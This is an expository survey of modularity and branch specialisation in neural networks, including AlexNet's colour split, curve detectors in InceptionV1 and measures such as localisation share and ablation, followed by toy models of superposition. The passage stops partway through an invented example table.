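# Neuron-level modularity across the depth of neural networks, and the role of superposition

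## Neurons, features, branches and ways to measure specialisation

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units, called neurons, arranged in successive layers. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between neurons until the network does some task well, such as naming the animal in a photograph. In some networks, neurons with related functions end up together without an engineer assigning them, so that one part of a layer responds to colour and another to curves. Researchers call this specialisation, or modularity, and borrow much of their vocabulary from neuroscience, where the same questions come up about areas of the brain. They study it partly for a practical reason. If each function is in a separate part of the network, an engineer can inspect it or switch it off without disrupting the others.

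The clearest examples of grouped neurons come from the first few layers of image networks. In deeper layers, some networks lose the visible grouping and others gain it. A popular explanation for the loss is that deep layers use the same neurons to represent several features, so the grouping may still exist but be hidden.

### A small image network

A network that names the animal in a photograph of 100 by 100 pixels receives three numbers for each pixel, for red, green and blue. Its first layer might have eight detectors. Each detector multiplies the 75 numbers in a patch of 5 by 5 pixels by weights, which are adjusted during training. It then adds up the products and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. An input raises the total if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative. The network slides each detector's 75 weights, called a filter, across the whole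 photograph and gets one output for every position. This operation is called a convolution. A filter with positive weights along a diagonal and negative weights on both sides of it gives a high output wherever the photograph contains a bright diagonal line.

A neuron is one detector at one position, and it has a single activation value for each photograph. The copies of a detector at different positions share their weights, so people usually count each detector (called a channel) as one neuron. By that count, the first layer here has eight neurons.

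The second layer does the same to the outputs of the first, with 5 × 5 × 8 = 200 weights per detector, and a third layer takes the outputs of the second. Depth is the number of layers between the input and the layer in question. Deeper detectors generally respond to more complicated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced how this happens in InceptionV1, an image network from 2014. A curve detector there gets strong positive weights from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. These weights lie along an arc, so the neuron is most active when small pieces of curve line up into a larger one. Several layers later, detectors for eyes, snouts and fur combine into detectors for dog heads.

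A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve in a certain orientation. In the simplest arrangement, each feature has its own neuron. A neuron that responds to one kind of thing is monosemantic, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several kinds. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they found no subtle quality that the three share. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because it depends on what one counts as a single feature (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*).

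### Branches, residual blocks and experts

In the small network, every second-layer detector takes input from all eight first-layer detectors. A designer could instead split both layers in half and connect each half of the second layer to a different half of the first, with the third layer taking input from both halves of the second. Each connected pair of halves is then a branch. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) defines branches as sequences of layers that temporarily have no access to parallel information that later layers will receive. InceptionV1 has nine blocks of four branches each, and the branches differ in size and filter width.

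A residual block divides a network less sharply. It computes something from its input and adds the result to that input instead of replacing it. After two blocks, f and g, an input x has become x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)). Later layers take this running sum, called the residual stream in language models, as their input. Voss and colleagues suggest viewing f and g as parallel branches because both add to the same sum, though they are only partly parallel, since g's input includes f(x).

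Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, alternate between two kinds of residual block. Attention blocks move information between positions in the text. Feedforward blocks, or MLPs, process each position separately, and their hidden units are the "neurons" in most research on language models. A mixture of experts splits a feedforward block into many smaller experts and adds a router that sends each token (a word or a piece of one) to only a few of them. In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) studied a Switch Transformer with 16 experts per layer, where the router sends each token to one expert. They also studied T5, an ordinary transformer without a router, by grouping its neurons into "experts" after training, which does not change what T5 computes.

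### Wiring, function and meaning

A network can be wired into separate modules without those modules doing different jobs. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) distinguishes structural from functional modularity. A structural module has much denser connections within itself than to the rest of the network. Structural modularity is usually measured by Q, which compares the share of connections inside modules with the share expected from random wiring. Functional modularity concerns what the modules do, and one sign of it is that damage to one module leaves the work of the others intact.

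A network can be highly modular in structure while its modules are only weakly specialised. In Béna and Goodman's toy networks, pairs of modules showed only weak specialisation even with Q above 0.4, where the ceiling is 0.5. At a Q of 0.4 in that design, only one in nine of the possible connections between the modules exists. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that forcing the weights to cluster into modules lowered accuracy, and that the modules still developed no meaningful roles.

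Neurons that each have a single meaning do not necessarily form separate modules for different tasks. In an invented example, a layer of four neurons receives figures made of up to four strokes, along the top, right, bottom and left sides of a square. Each neuron is active exactly when its own stroke is present, so each has one meaning. The network must name both the figure and the figure that a quarter-turn would produce. Both tasks need all four neurons, so the layer does not divide into one module per task.

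The layer has four perfectly monosemantic neurons but no modules. There are 16 figures, counting the empty square. Switching off the "top" neuron makes the network fail on the eight figures with a top stroke in both the naming task and the turning task, and the same holds for the other three neurons and their strokes. Deleting a weighted combination of the four activations does not separate the tasks either. Every figure has exactly one turned version, so any damage that makes two figures indistinguishable for one task makes them indistinguishable for the other.

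Conversely, computation can be modular even when single neurons are not specialised. Suppose one neuron carries A + B and another carries A − B, where A is a signal about colour and B is a signal about shape. Both neurons respond to colour and shape, and switching off either neuron damages both signals. But subtracting the average of the two activations from each neuron removes the colour signal and leaves the shape signal. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue that researchers have often mistaken unspecialised neurons for non-modular computation. They distinguish three levels of modularity by how freely one may recombine the neurons before looking for modules.

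### Four measures and their weaknesses

The simplest way to measure specialisation is to label a layer's neurons by what they respond to, then count how many with the same label are in the same branch and compare that with the number expected by chance. For example, in one early layer of InceptionV1, Voss and colleagues found all nine detectors for colour versus black and white in a branch with 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. If detectors were placed in branches at random, each would have a one-in-eight chance of being in that branch, and the chance of all nine being there would be (1/8)⁹, or less than one in a hundred million.

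The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that neurons scatter independently, which is doubtful. Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest how much this can matter. For many pairs of word senses, they picked the neurons that best distinguished the two senses, then tested whether each expert held more of these neurons than random scatter would give it. In the trained Switch Transformer, 35 per cent of the experts passed. When they grouped the neurons at random instead, 23 per cent of the groups still passed, compared with 0.2 per cent in an untrained network. This is probably because the same neurons do well on many pairs, so a random group that happens to include a few of them looks specialised for many pairs too. A fair baseline is therefore a random grouping of neurons from the same trained network. Even with this baseline, a count cannot separate the effect of a branch's isolation from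 the effects of its other properties. For example, the small InceptionV1 branches also have the widest filters, and some features may need that width.

Counting specialised neurons also depends on being able to label each neuron, and polysemantic neurons don't fit a single label. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by overlapping them, so that each feature involves several neurons and each neuron several features. This causes little interference as long as the features that share neurons rarely occur together. Olah and colleagues found an example in InceptionV1, where cars and dogs share neurons.

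A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to express a layer's activations using a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has a list of weights, one per neuron, that defines the combination of neurons representing it.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used such lists to locate features instead of neurons. The localisation share is the fraction of a feature's weight that falls on a given branch's neurons, and Gorton leaves out negative weights. If a feature has weights of 0.6 and 0.2 on two neurons inside the branch and 0.2 on one neuron outside it, its share is 80 per cent.

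Gorton concedes that nobody knows how large a share should count as "concentrated on a branch", especially when branches differ in size. In the InceptionV1 layer mixed3b, the branch with 5×5 filters has 96 of the 480 neurons. A feature spread evenly over the layer would have a 20 per cent share in this branch if the share were computed by addition. Gorton computes a norm instead, and if that is the usual one (the square root of the sum of squares), the same feature scores about 45 per cent. A percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what an even spread would score. Any faults in the dictionary also affect the share. One of Gorton's features responded to two curves in very different orientations, and when Gorton trained new autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active features, that feature shrank while two single-curve features grew.

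In language models, which often have no explicit branches, researchers more often measure how well a single neuron's activation predicts a label, such as "this word is French". Gurnee and colleagues use precision, the fraction of the neuron's firings that fall on French words, and recall, the fraction of French words on which it fires. Their main score, F1, is twice their product divided by their sum. If a sample contains 240 French words and a neuron fires on 80 words, 60 of them French, its precision is 0.75, its recall 0.25 and its F1 0.375. High precision with low recall may mean that the neuron represents something narrower than the label, perhaps French nouns. High recall with low precision may mean that it represents something broader, or that it is polysemantic.

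Which neurons seem specialised depends heavily on the examples without the label. If politicians are compared only with other people, a neuron for politics in general will look like a politician neuron, and if they are compared with random words, so will a neuron for people. Even with good labels, localisation of this kind is only a correlation, as He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) stress, so the network may not use the neuron.

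Ablation means switching off a neuron, weight or direction to see what the network can no longer do. A single ablation result is weak evidence of a module. If removing part A ruins shape recognition but spares colour recognition, shape may just be the harder task, which any damage would disrupt first. A double dissociation rules out this explanation because removing A harms shape and spares colour, while removing B does the opposite. Saha and colleagues use double dissociation as their criterion for functional modularity.

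Ablation can make a part look less important than it is. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which a later layer appears to take over the function of an ablated layer of attention heads. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) offer a more modest explanation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. Some later components always counteract the ablated one, and this opposition disappears when its signal is removed. In four language models that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 later components changed their contribution roughly linearly with the amount of signal removed, and 52 of those had been counteracting the ablated component. Researchers "switch off" a neuron by setting it to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input. Ahmad and colleagues treat these as different doses of the same intervention, so two ablation studies can get different results simply because their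 doses differ.

A double dissociation also does not prove that modules exist. *Commentary on Thomas* recounts a 1995 experiment in which Plaut trained one network to map the spelling of words to their meanings. Concrete words had more semantic features than abstract ones and benefited more from the network's recurrent (looping) connections. Damaging those connections impaired performance on concrete words more, and damaging the feedforward connections impaired performance on abstract words more, yet the network had no separate module for either. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* adds that if many copies of a network with a single mechanism are damaged, the tails of an ordinary bell curve of results will look like a double dissociation. Choosing A and B beforehand and testing on fresh inputs, as Saha and colleagues do, guards against this statistical error, but would not have prevented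 a false inference of modules in Plaut's network.

### The question in three parts

Branches specialise if features of one type cluster in one branch more than they would under a fair chance baseline. Do branches specialise in this sense, and how does this change with depth? Where the clustering fades, is superposition the reason?

A yes to the question about superposition can mean two things. Features may stay within their own branches but share neurons there. The labels then fail and the count drops, but the localisation share stays high, and the specialisation still exists but is hard to see. Gorton raises this possibility for deeper layers of InceptionV1. Alternatively, a single feature may spread across neurons in several branches, which is cross-branch superposition if those neurons also carry other features. The localisation share then falls too, and the specialisation is lost. A low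 share does not establish superposition by itself, because a feature can spread over several branches even in a layer with more neurons than it needs.

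## AlexNet and the early layers of InceptionV1

AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, is the earliest known network whose branches specialised without anyone planning it. A variant of it won that year's ImageNet competition, in which a program gets five guesses at what a photograph shows, with an error rate of 15.3 per cent against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton explain in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that they split the network because a single graphics card had 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the network they wanted. They put half of each convolutional layer on one card and half on another, and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers.

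The first layer has 96 filters, 48 on each card. Each filter in the second layer takes input only from the 48 on its own card. Filters in the third layer take input from both cards, and those in the fourth and fifth layers again take input only from their own card. So AlexNet has two pairs of branches, one in layers 1 and 2 and the other in layers 3 to 5.

After training, one half of the first layer was mainly black-and-white Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes in a particular orientation. The other half was mainly colour detectors with a low spatial frequency, meaning that their weights change slowly across the filter. For *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues generated images that strongly activate each neuron, and these show the same division in the second layer. The two halves have the same number of filters, all the same width, and both receive the whole photograph.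 In the network's design, they differed only in their random starting weights.

### How often the colour split comes back

Voss and colleagues report that retraining AlexNet consistently reproduces the split. They also report it in other architectures whose first few layers are divided in two, including when those networks are trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet. They give no counts for these results.

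Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2018), in *Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network*, also found colour and brightness information segregated in AlexNet's early layers. The degree of segregation varied between the 35 copies they trained, but in 32 of them it was higher than chance would explain.

Tamura (2024), in *An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams*, built a version of AlexNet whose two streams stay separate through all five convolutional layers, and trained 16 copies from random weights. Tamura scored the colour selectivity of each first-layer filter as 0.5 − 0.5r, where r is the lowest of the three pairwise correlations between its red, green and blue weights. The score is 0 if the weights for all three colours are identical and 1 if the weights for two of them are exactly opposite. In one copy, the median score was 0.46 in one stream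 and 0.005 in the other.

The streams differed significantly in colour selectivity in 12 of the 16 copies, in orientation selectivity in 10, and in spatial frequency in 10. Only eight copies showed all three differences, so "consistently" is a little strong, at least for Tamura's version. The split also seems to make no difference to performance, since the correlation between accuracy and the size of the colour difference was 0.03 across the 16 copies.

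### Counting neurons in InceptionV1

InceptionV1's branches are less alike than AlexNet's. Each of its nine blocks has four branches. Three use 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters respectively, and the fourth takes the maximum over a small neighbourhood (pooling) before applying 1×1 filters. Voss and colleagues concentrated on the 5×5 branches in three consecutive blocks. Each of these branches starts with a bottleneck, a set of 1×1 filters that compresses the previous block's output before the 5×5 filters, which need more computation, process it. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014), which introduced the network, gives the sizes below.

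| Block | Neurons in the block | Neurons in the 5×5 branch | Share of the block | Channels in the bottleneck | What the 5×5 branch contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 256 | 32 | 12.5% | 16 | all 9 detectors for black and white against colour |
| mixed3b | 480 | 96 | 20% | 32 | all 30 curve-related neurons |
| mixed4a | 512 | 48 | 9.4% | 16 | apparently complex shapes and 3D geometry (no count) |

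The curve-related group in mixed3b includes double curves, circles, spirals and S-shapes as well as simple curves. The same branch also has a disproportionate number of detectors for boundaries, eyes and fur, many of which share components with curves.

The rough figure of (1/8)⁹ for the nine detectors in mixed3a treats each placement as a separate draw. But a place in the branch that one detector occupies is no longer free for the next, so the exact chance is lower. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, the chance that nine randomly placed neurons all land among the 32 is

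C(32, 9) / C(256, 9) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹,

or about 2.5 in a billion. For the curves it is C(96, 30) / C(480, 30) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻²³. Both agree with the looser limits that Voss and colleagues print, one in 10⁸ and one in 10²⁰.

One objection is that the researchers chose the categories after looking at the neurons, and anyone who browses a layer for long enough will find some category that happens to fall in one branch. A generous correction is to suppose they considered a thousand categories in each of four branches in each of nine blocks, which gives 36,000 chances to find a coincidence as unlikely as the one in mixed3a. The probability of at least one is then below 36,000 × 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, or about one in eleven thousand. The same correction hardly matters for the curves. The result also doesn't depend on perfect labels. If the researchers had missed two more black-and-white detectors in mixed3a because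 they were outside the branch, the chance of finding at least nine of eleven inside it would still be only about one in nine million.

Bias in the labels is harder to correct for. "Curve-related" is a judgement, and a person who has seen spirals and S-shapes side by side in one branch may be more likely to group them together. Having someone label the neurons without knowing their branches would remove this bias. Some support comes from a method that doesn't rely on labelled neurons. Gorton found curve detectors among the sparse autoencoder features most localised to this branch, where the highest share was about 80 per cent.

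Even with perfect labels, these probabilities rule out only the possibility that neurons are distributed among branches independently of one another, which is an unrealistic baseline here. All nine detectors in mixed3a respond to much the same thing, so they probably need much the same inputs, and a branch whose bottleneck carries those inputs would work for all of them. The figure of 10⁻²³ is good evidence that curve detectors cluster, but it does not measure how strongly the branch specialises.

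Voss and colleagues mention that the branch's wide filters might be the cause, but they point out that mixed3a and mixed3b are adjacent, work at the same scale and contain fairly similar features. If width alone were the cause, the 5×5 branch of mixed3a should have some curve detectors and the 5×5 branch of mixed3b some colour detectors, but they found neither.

This is a good reply to the claim that width alone is responsible. Width could still play a part, with the widest filters going to whichever features benefit most from them at that depth, perhaps colour comparisons in one block and larger curves in the next. The two 5×5 branches also differ in size and in their bottlenecks. The clean test is to train a network whose branches all have the same filter width. AlexNet provides that test for colour, because both of its halves use 11×11 filters in the first layer. The evidence for curves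 is weaker. Voss and colleagues say that curve branches seem to be common in other models, but they have carefully characterised only the one in mixed3b.

### Why identical branches become different

Voss and colleagues propose a feedback loop between the layers of a branch. Suppose that early in training, one half of AlexNet's first layer has slightly more colour detectors than the other. Second-layer neurons on that side can then build colour features more easily, so training pushes more of them towards colour. These neurons make the first layer's colour signals more useful, which pushes more of the first layer on that side towards colour. The same process favours edges on the other side, so a small random difference grows until one half mostly detects colour and the other mostly detects edges. Voss and colleagues call this an intuition, and they did not follow a network through training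 to test it.

The loop needs a branch with at least two layers. Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, found specialisation in branches that consist of a single neuron, so something else must be able to cause it too. They studied networks of M branches that have the same architecture and whose outputs are simply added:

f(x) = v₁(x) + v₂(x) + … + v_M(x).

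Training changes each weight in proportion to the gradient of the loss L, which measures the network's error. For a weight w in branch k, the gradient for one example is a product of two factors:

∂L/∂w = (∂v_k/∂w) · (∂L/∂f).

The second factor, which Brokman and Gilboa call the collaborative part, is the same for every branch. With a squared loss, it is f(x) − y, the network's total output minus the target. The first factor, the distributive part, is how much the branch's own output changes with the weight. An example changes a branch only if the network as a whole still gets that example wrong and the branch is sensitive to it.

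A made-up example shows how this can lead branches to specialise. Two branches, each with one neuron, compute wx + b and apply a leaky ReLU, which keeps positive values unchanged and multiplies negative values by 0.01. Their outputs are added, and for the input x = 1 the total should be 1. Branch A computes 0.6 and outputs 0.6, while branch B computes −1 and outputs −0.01. The total is 0.59, which is 0.41 too low, and both branches receive the same error. But changing A's weight affects the total a hundred times as much as changing B's, so training changes A's weight a hundred times as fast. Soon A alone brings the total to 1 and the error disappears. B then stops learning from this example while its output is still close to zero, which leaves it free to learn from other examples.

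Brokman and Gilboa trained toy networks of this kind, with between two and 30 branches, on two problems, using only four training examples. For the first problem, they trained 1,000 networks for each number of branches. Networks with more branches were more likely to solve it, and nearly all those with ten or more did. For the second, they called a branch active if its response was at least a tenth as large as the largest branch's response. The number of active branches hardly changed as they added branches, and one network with 20 branches had only three active. Sometimes, though, two branches shared an example.

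They then trained a 16-branch network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each branch was a slimmed-down residual network with about 80,000 weights. Some branches specialised in certain classes, and others contributed almost nothing. Two branches specialised in different kinds of picture within the same classes. One was most confident about close-ups of the heads of horses, deer and large birds, and the other about pictures of their whole bodies. In a nine-branch network that generated faces, the branches' outputs separated into features such as highlights, diffuse light, hue and texture. As in AlexNet, the branches had the same design, so filter width can't explain the specialisation.

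The paper uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, to explain why such a division would be stable. Each entry gives the effect of a small change in one weight on the gradient of another. For a squared loss and two weights in different branches k and l, the entry for one example is the product of ∂v_k/∂w_k and ∂v_l/∂w_l, which is zero if either branch is insensitive to the example. If no two branches are sensitive to the same examples, all entries between branches are zero and the Hessian has one separate block per branch. A small disturbance in one branch then does not affect the training of the others. Brokman and Gilboa computed the part of the Hessian for first-layer weights in the CIFAR-10 network and found that it was close to this form.

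Brokman and Gilboa conjecture that training leads to such a state, but their argument rests on strong assumptions. They assume that when training ends, the gradient is roughly zero for each example separately, and that the network fits few examples perfectly, so the shared error is usually not zero. The distributive part must then be zero or at right angles to the error, and they consider zero more likely for most weights. But training can end when the gradients only cancel on average over many examples. The second assumption also fails in their own successful toy networks, which fit all four examples almost perfectly, so the shared error and the gradient are roughly zero whether or not the branches have specialised. The simpler observation that branches compete to remove a shared error doesn't depend on the conjecture.

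The competition explains why branches become different, but not why one of them so often specialises in colour. The formula doesn't favour a split between colour and edges over, say, a split between vertical and horizontal edges. The feedback loop doesn't either, unless colour features in one layer are already more useful for computing colour features in the next layer than for computing edge features.

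### The same division in networks without branches

Voss and colleagues suspected that ordinary networks already have this structure and that branches only make it visible. The first layer of an ordinary network also has Gabor filters and colour detectors. If the colour detectors connect mostly to one set of second-layer neurons and the Gabor filters mostly to another, the network would lose very little by being split in two along that line.

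To test this, they took the weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches, and ignored the signs, so that a strong inhibitory connection counts as much as a strong excitatory one. They applied singular value decomposition, which breaks a table of numbers into a sum of simpler patterns, called factors, in order of strength. Each factor gives every neuron in both layers a score, and neurons with similar scores tend to have similar connections.

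A small invented table shows what to look for. Each of the two layers has two colour neurons and two edge neurons, and the connections have a strength of 0.9 within a family and 0.1 between families:

| | Colour 1 | Colour 2 | Edge 1 | Edge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Colour 3** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Colour 4** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Edge 3** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Edge 4** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

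The strongest factor here, with a strength of 2.0, gives every neuron the same score and reflects only that all the numbers are positive. The second, with a strength of 1.6, gives colour neurons positive scores and edge neurons negative ones. Subtracting the average, 0.5, from every entry beforehand removes the first factor, so the one that separates colour neurons from edge neurons becomes the strongest.

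The first factor Voss and colleagues reported in InceptionV1 separated colour from black and white, and the second seemed to be spatial frequency. They probably subtracted averages, since PCA normally does and they call these "weight PCA experiments" in their list of contributions. They found colour and frequency again in a copy of InceptionV1 trained on Places.

This is reasonable evidence that the two families have different connections even without branches. How separate they are is less clear. Even a table of random numbers has a strongest factor, and colour could be the strongest factor here even if many connections crossed between the families. A better measure would compare the strength of the crossing connections with their strength after the weights are shuffled, but Voss and colleagues don't report this. *Deep Roots* (2016) offers some indirect support. It found that AlexNet variants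 with a moderate number of separate filter groups had far fewer weights than a network without groups, but about the same error. The connections that grouping removes can't have been very important, or at least the network can learn to do without them.

If frequency is the next most important division after colour, as the second factor suggests, a first layer with more than two branches should divide by frequency as well. Voss and colleagues tested this prediction by training a small ImageNet model with four branches in its first layer and a design roughly like InceptionV1's after that. One branch had high-frequency black-and-white filters, and another had medium-frequency filters, mostly black-and-white. The remaining two had medium-frequency and low-frequency colour filters.

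That was a single network, but Tamura got a similar result with a three-stream AlexNet. One stream was strongly colour-selective and preferred the lowest frequencies, averaging 0.48 cycles across the filter. The other two had hardly any colour selectivity and differed in frequency, averaging 0.90 and 2.31 cycles. Tamura also found the colour split in the first layers of two-stream versions of two other image networks, VGG11 and ResNet26, based on one trained copy of each.

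In a comment published with *Branch Specialization*, the neuroscientists Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes write that many of their colleagues would expect each area of the neocortex to need its own developmental instructions to specialise. Similar specialisation emerges in these networks without branch-specific rules, which suggests to Nolan and Hawes that the mechanisms that initially separate the pathways may be critical.

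### What happens in deeper layers

AlexNet's later layers also have branches, but Voss and colleagues found only very subtle specialisation there. They saw no overall division like the one between colour and edges. There seemed instead to be dozens of small clusters of neurons, each assigned to one branch or the other, but the researchers were not confident this was more than noise.

This might be an effect of depth, but AlexNet's third layer also takes input from both cards, so any division in the first two layers has to form again from mixed signals. In Tamura's version, the streams stay separate until the final fully connected layers, and the colour split persists. The streams differed significantly in colour in 15 of the 16 copies at layers 2 and 3, and in all 16 at layers 4 and 5. Copies with a large colour difference in the first layer tended to have a large one in later layers too,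 which suggests that the deeper layers partly inherit it.

Tamura's result shows that a colour split can survive through five layers if the branches stay apart, so mixing at layer 3 explains AlexNet's fading at least as well as depth does. The rise from 12 copies to 16 does not show that specialisation grows with depth. For the deeper layers, whose weights no longer correspond to red, green and blue, Tamura used a different measure, the colours of a generated image that strongly activates each filter. If those layers also have more filters, as in the original AlexNet, a difference of the same size is easier to detect there.

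Tamura also compared how the two streams represent 1,000 photographs, by checking whether pairs that produce similar responses in one stream's filters also do so in the other's. The median correlation between the streams fell from 0.82 in the first layer to 0.33 in the fifth, so the streams become less alike with depth. But two streams that start from different random weights and never exchange information might diverge even if neither specialised in anything a person could name.

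Deleting whole streams gave a less clear result. In one copy, the correct label was among the network's five best guesses for 52 per cent of photographs. This fell to 22 per cent without one stream and 29 per cent without the other. Tamura then ranked the 1,000 categories by how much accuracy they lost. For 27 of the 32 streams, deletion did significantly more harm to animate categories, mainly animals, than to inanimate ones. This harm tended to be greater when the deleted stream had more colour-selective filters in its first layer. The two streams clearly contribute different things, but this is not a double dissociation, because no stream's deletion did significantly more harm to inanimate categories than to animate ones.

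Voss and colleagues found much clearer specialisation in the later layers of other models, usually where a branch is only a small part of its layer. A branch with a tenth of a layer's neurons can consist largely of one or two families of features, whereas one with half the neurons has to contain about half of the layer's features, so it will look mixed even if every family stays in one branch. AlexNet's two equal branches therefore make it a poor place to look for specialisation in deep layers, which have many families.

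InceptionV1 is a better place to test whether specialisation fades with depth, because its 5×5 branches stay small. By the sizes that Szegedy and colleagues list, these branches make up between 9 and 20 per cent of the neurons in each of the nine blocks, with no steady trend. If specialisation fades in the deeper blocks, it is therefore not because the branches have grown. The pooling branch is equally small in mixed3a and smaller in mixed3b, although Voss and colleagues describe the 5×5 branch as the smallest.

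Depth may not weaken specialisation in residual networks, because adding layers also adds branches if residual blocks count as branches. Voss and colleagues report that they typically see residual blocks specialise in very deep networks such as ResNet-152. They suggest that a layer's exact position matters less there, so the blocks behave more like parallel branches than successive steps. They also expect the running sum of the blocks' outputs to be unusually polysemantic. They give no counts for residual blocks, so these claims remain tentative.

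Voss and colleagues' counts for InceptionV1 stop at mixed3b. The 5×5 branch of the next block, mixed4a, appears to specialise in complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry, but they had no full taxonomy of that block's neurons, so they couldn't tell how many such detectors were in the other branches. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, later looked for specialisation in mixed4a to mixed4e, using autoencoder features instead of labelled neurons.

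## Toy networks in which features share neurons

Searching for autoencoder features instead of labelled neurons makes sense if a layer represents more features than it has neurons, because some features then have no neuron of their own. Researchers can't check directly whether this is true of InceptionV1, because nobody has a complete list of its features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by inventing a set of features and training very small networks to store them.

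### The model

Each input is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is absent, with a value of zero, with probability S, which is called its sparsity. Otherwise it takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses this list x into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights with one column per feature, and column i is the direction that represents feature i in the hidden layer. Multiplying by Wᵀ compares the hidden activations with each of these directions. The bias b then shifts each result, and the ReLU sets negative results to zero. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is how much feature j leaks into the output for feature i.

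Training minimises a weighted squared error:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The weight Iᵢ is the feature's importance, or how much an error on that feature raises the loss. Important features get space in the hidden layer first. Sparsity largely determines whether features share that space.

Without the ReLU, the network does best by keeping the m most important features and dropping the others. With the ReLU, it does the same if every feature is always present. But when Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features and five hidden dimensions, the networks stored more than five features as the features became rarer. The less important features began to overlap first, and the most important ones followed as sparsity rose.

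### Five features in two dimensions

When a toy network has five features and two hidden dimensions, the feature directions can be drawn on paper. If the features are always present, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and does not represent the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, it represents four features as two pairs, and the members of each pair point in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represents all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

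In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31, while non-neighbouring directions are 144° apart and overlap by cos 144° ≈ −0.81. Suppose all directions have length 1, the bias is zero and only one feature is present, with a value of 1. The output for that feature is then correct, but its two neighbours each get an output of 0.31 although they are absent. The other two get −0.81 before the ReLU, which turns it into zero, so negative overlap causes no error here.

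The total squared error is 2 × 0.31² ≈ 0.19. A network that kept two features and ignored three would make no error when the feature present was one of the two, and an error of 1 otherwise. If all five features are equally likely, its average error is 0.6, about three times the pentagon's.

The pentagon does badly when many features are present together. If all five have a value of 1, their directions cancel and every output is zero. The error is then 5, compared with 3 for the network that ignores three features. With two features present, the error is only 0.19 if they are neighbours, but 1.69 if they are 144° apart, because they then nearly cancel each other.

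Overlap causes less error when features are rare, because they seldom occur together. If each of five features is present in 5 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, about 77 per cent of inputs contain no feature, 20 per cent contain one and only 2 per cent contain more. Elhage and colleagues found that the feature directions formed a regular pentagon at this frequency when all five features were equally important. Trained networks reduce the error further than these figures suggest by learning a slightly negative bias, which removes some of the leakage, and lengthening the directions to compensate.

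### Why an activation function favours single neurons

The pentagon can have any orientation. Rotating all the directions by the same angle replaces W with OW, where O is the rotation matrix. Since (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW, every output stays the same. Neither of the two hidden units has a meaning of its own, because an equally good network could have any other pair of axes.

This changes if the hidden layer has its own activation function, so that h = ReLU(Wx). Suppose two features have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which are at right angles. When only the second is present, with a value of 1, the ReLU turns the hidden activations from (0.71, −0.71) into (0.71, 0). The dot product of this result with each direction is about 0.5, so these values don't show which feature was present. With the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the ReLU would leave the activations unchanged. Elhage and colleagues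 say that such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that something in its design makes the individual neurons special directions. This encourages features to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it.

In this first version, however, the hidden ReLU only makes the features harder to store. If the hidden layer has a bias, the network uses it to shift all the activations above zero, where the ReLU has no effect. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks to compute the absolute value of each feature, which requires the ReLU. Two neurons can compute it for one feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

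Elhage and colleagues gave each network 100 features and 40 neurons, enough for 20 features without any sharing. When features were present all the time, or 30 per cent of the time, every neuron was monosemantic. At 10 per cent, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic. At 1 per cent, the layer contained both monosemantic and highly polysemantic neurons, and the monosemantic ones tended to represent the most important features. At 0.1 per cent, the researchers judged all the neurons highly polysemantic. The shortage of neurons was the same in every case, so a shortage alone doesn't make neurons polysemantic, and in these networks the features also had to be rare.

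Conversely, neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that rotating a set of features that are all at right angles to each other can make every neuron polysemantic, even though no two features overlap. They therefore define features as being in superposition when their directions overlap but a decoder can still recover each one, regardless of what individual neurons respond to.

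### A fifth feature in two branches

None of these toy networks has branches, but a small invented example shows what superposition could do to branch specialisation. A layer has two branches of two neurons each. Branch A represents two curve features and branch B two colour features, and each feature raises the activation of one neuron by 1. The network then adds a fifth feature, which raises one neuron in each branch:

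| Feature | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | Localisation share in A |
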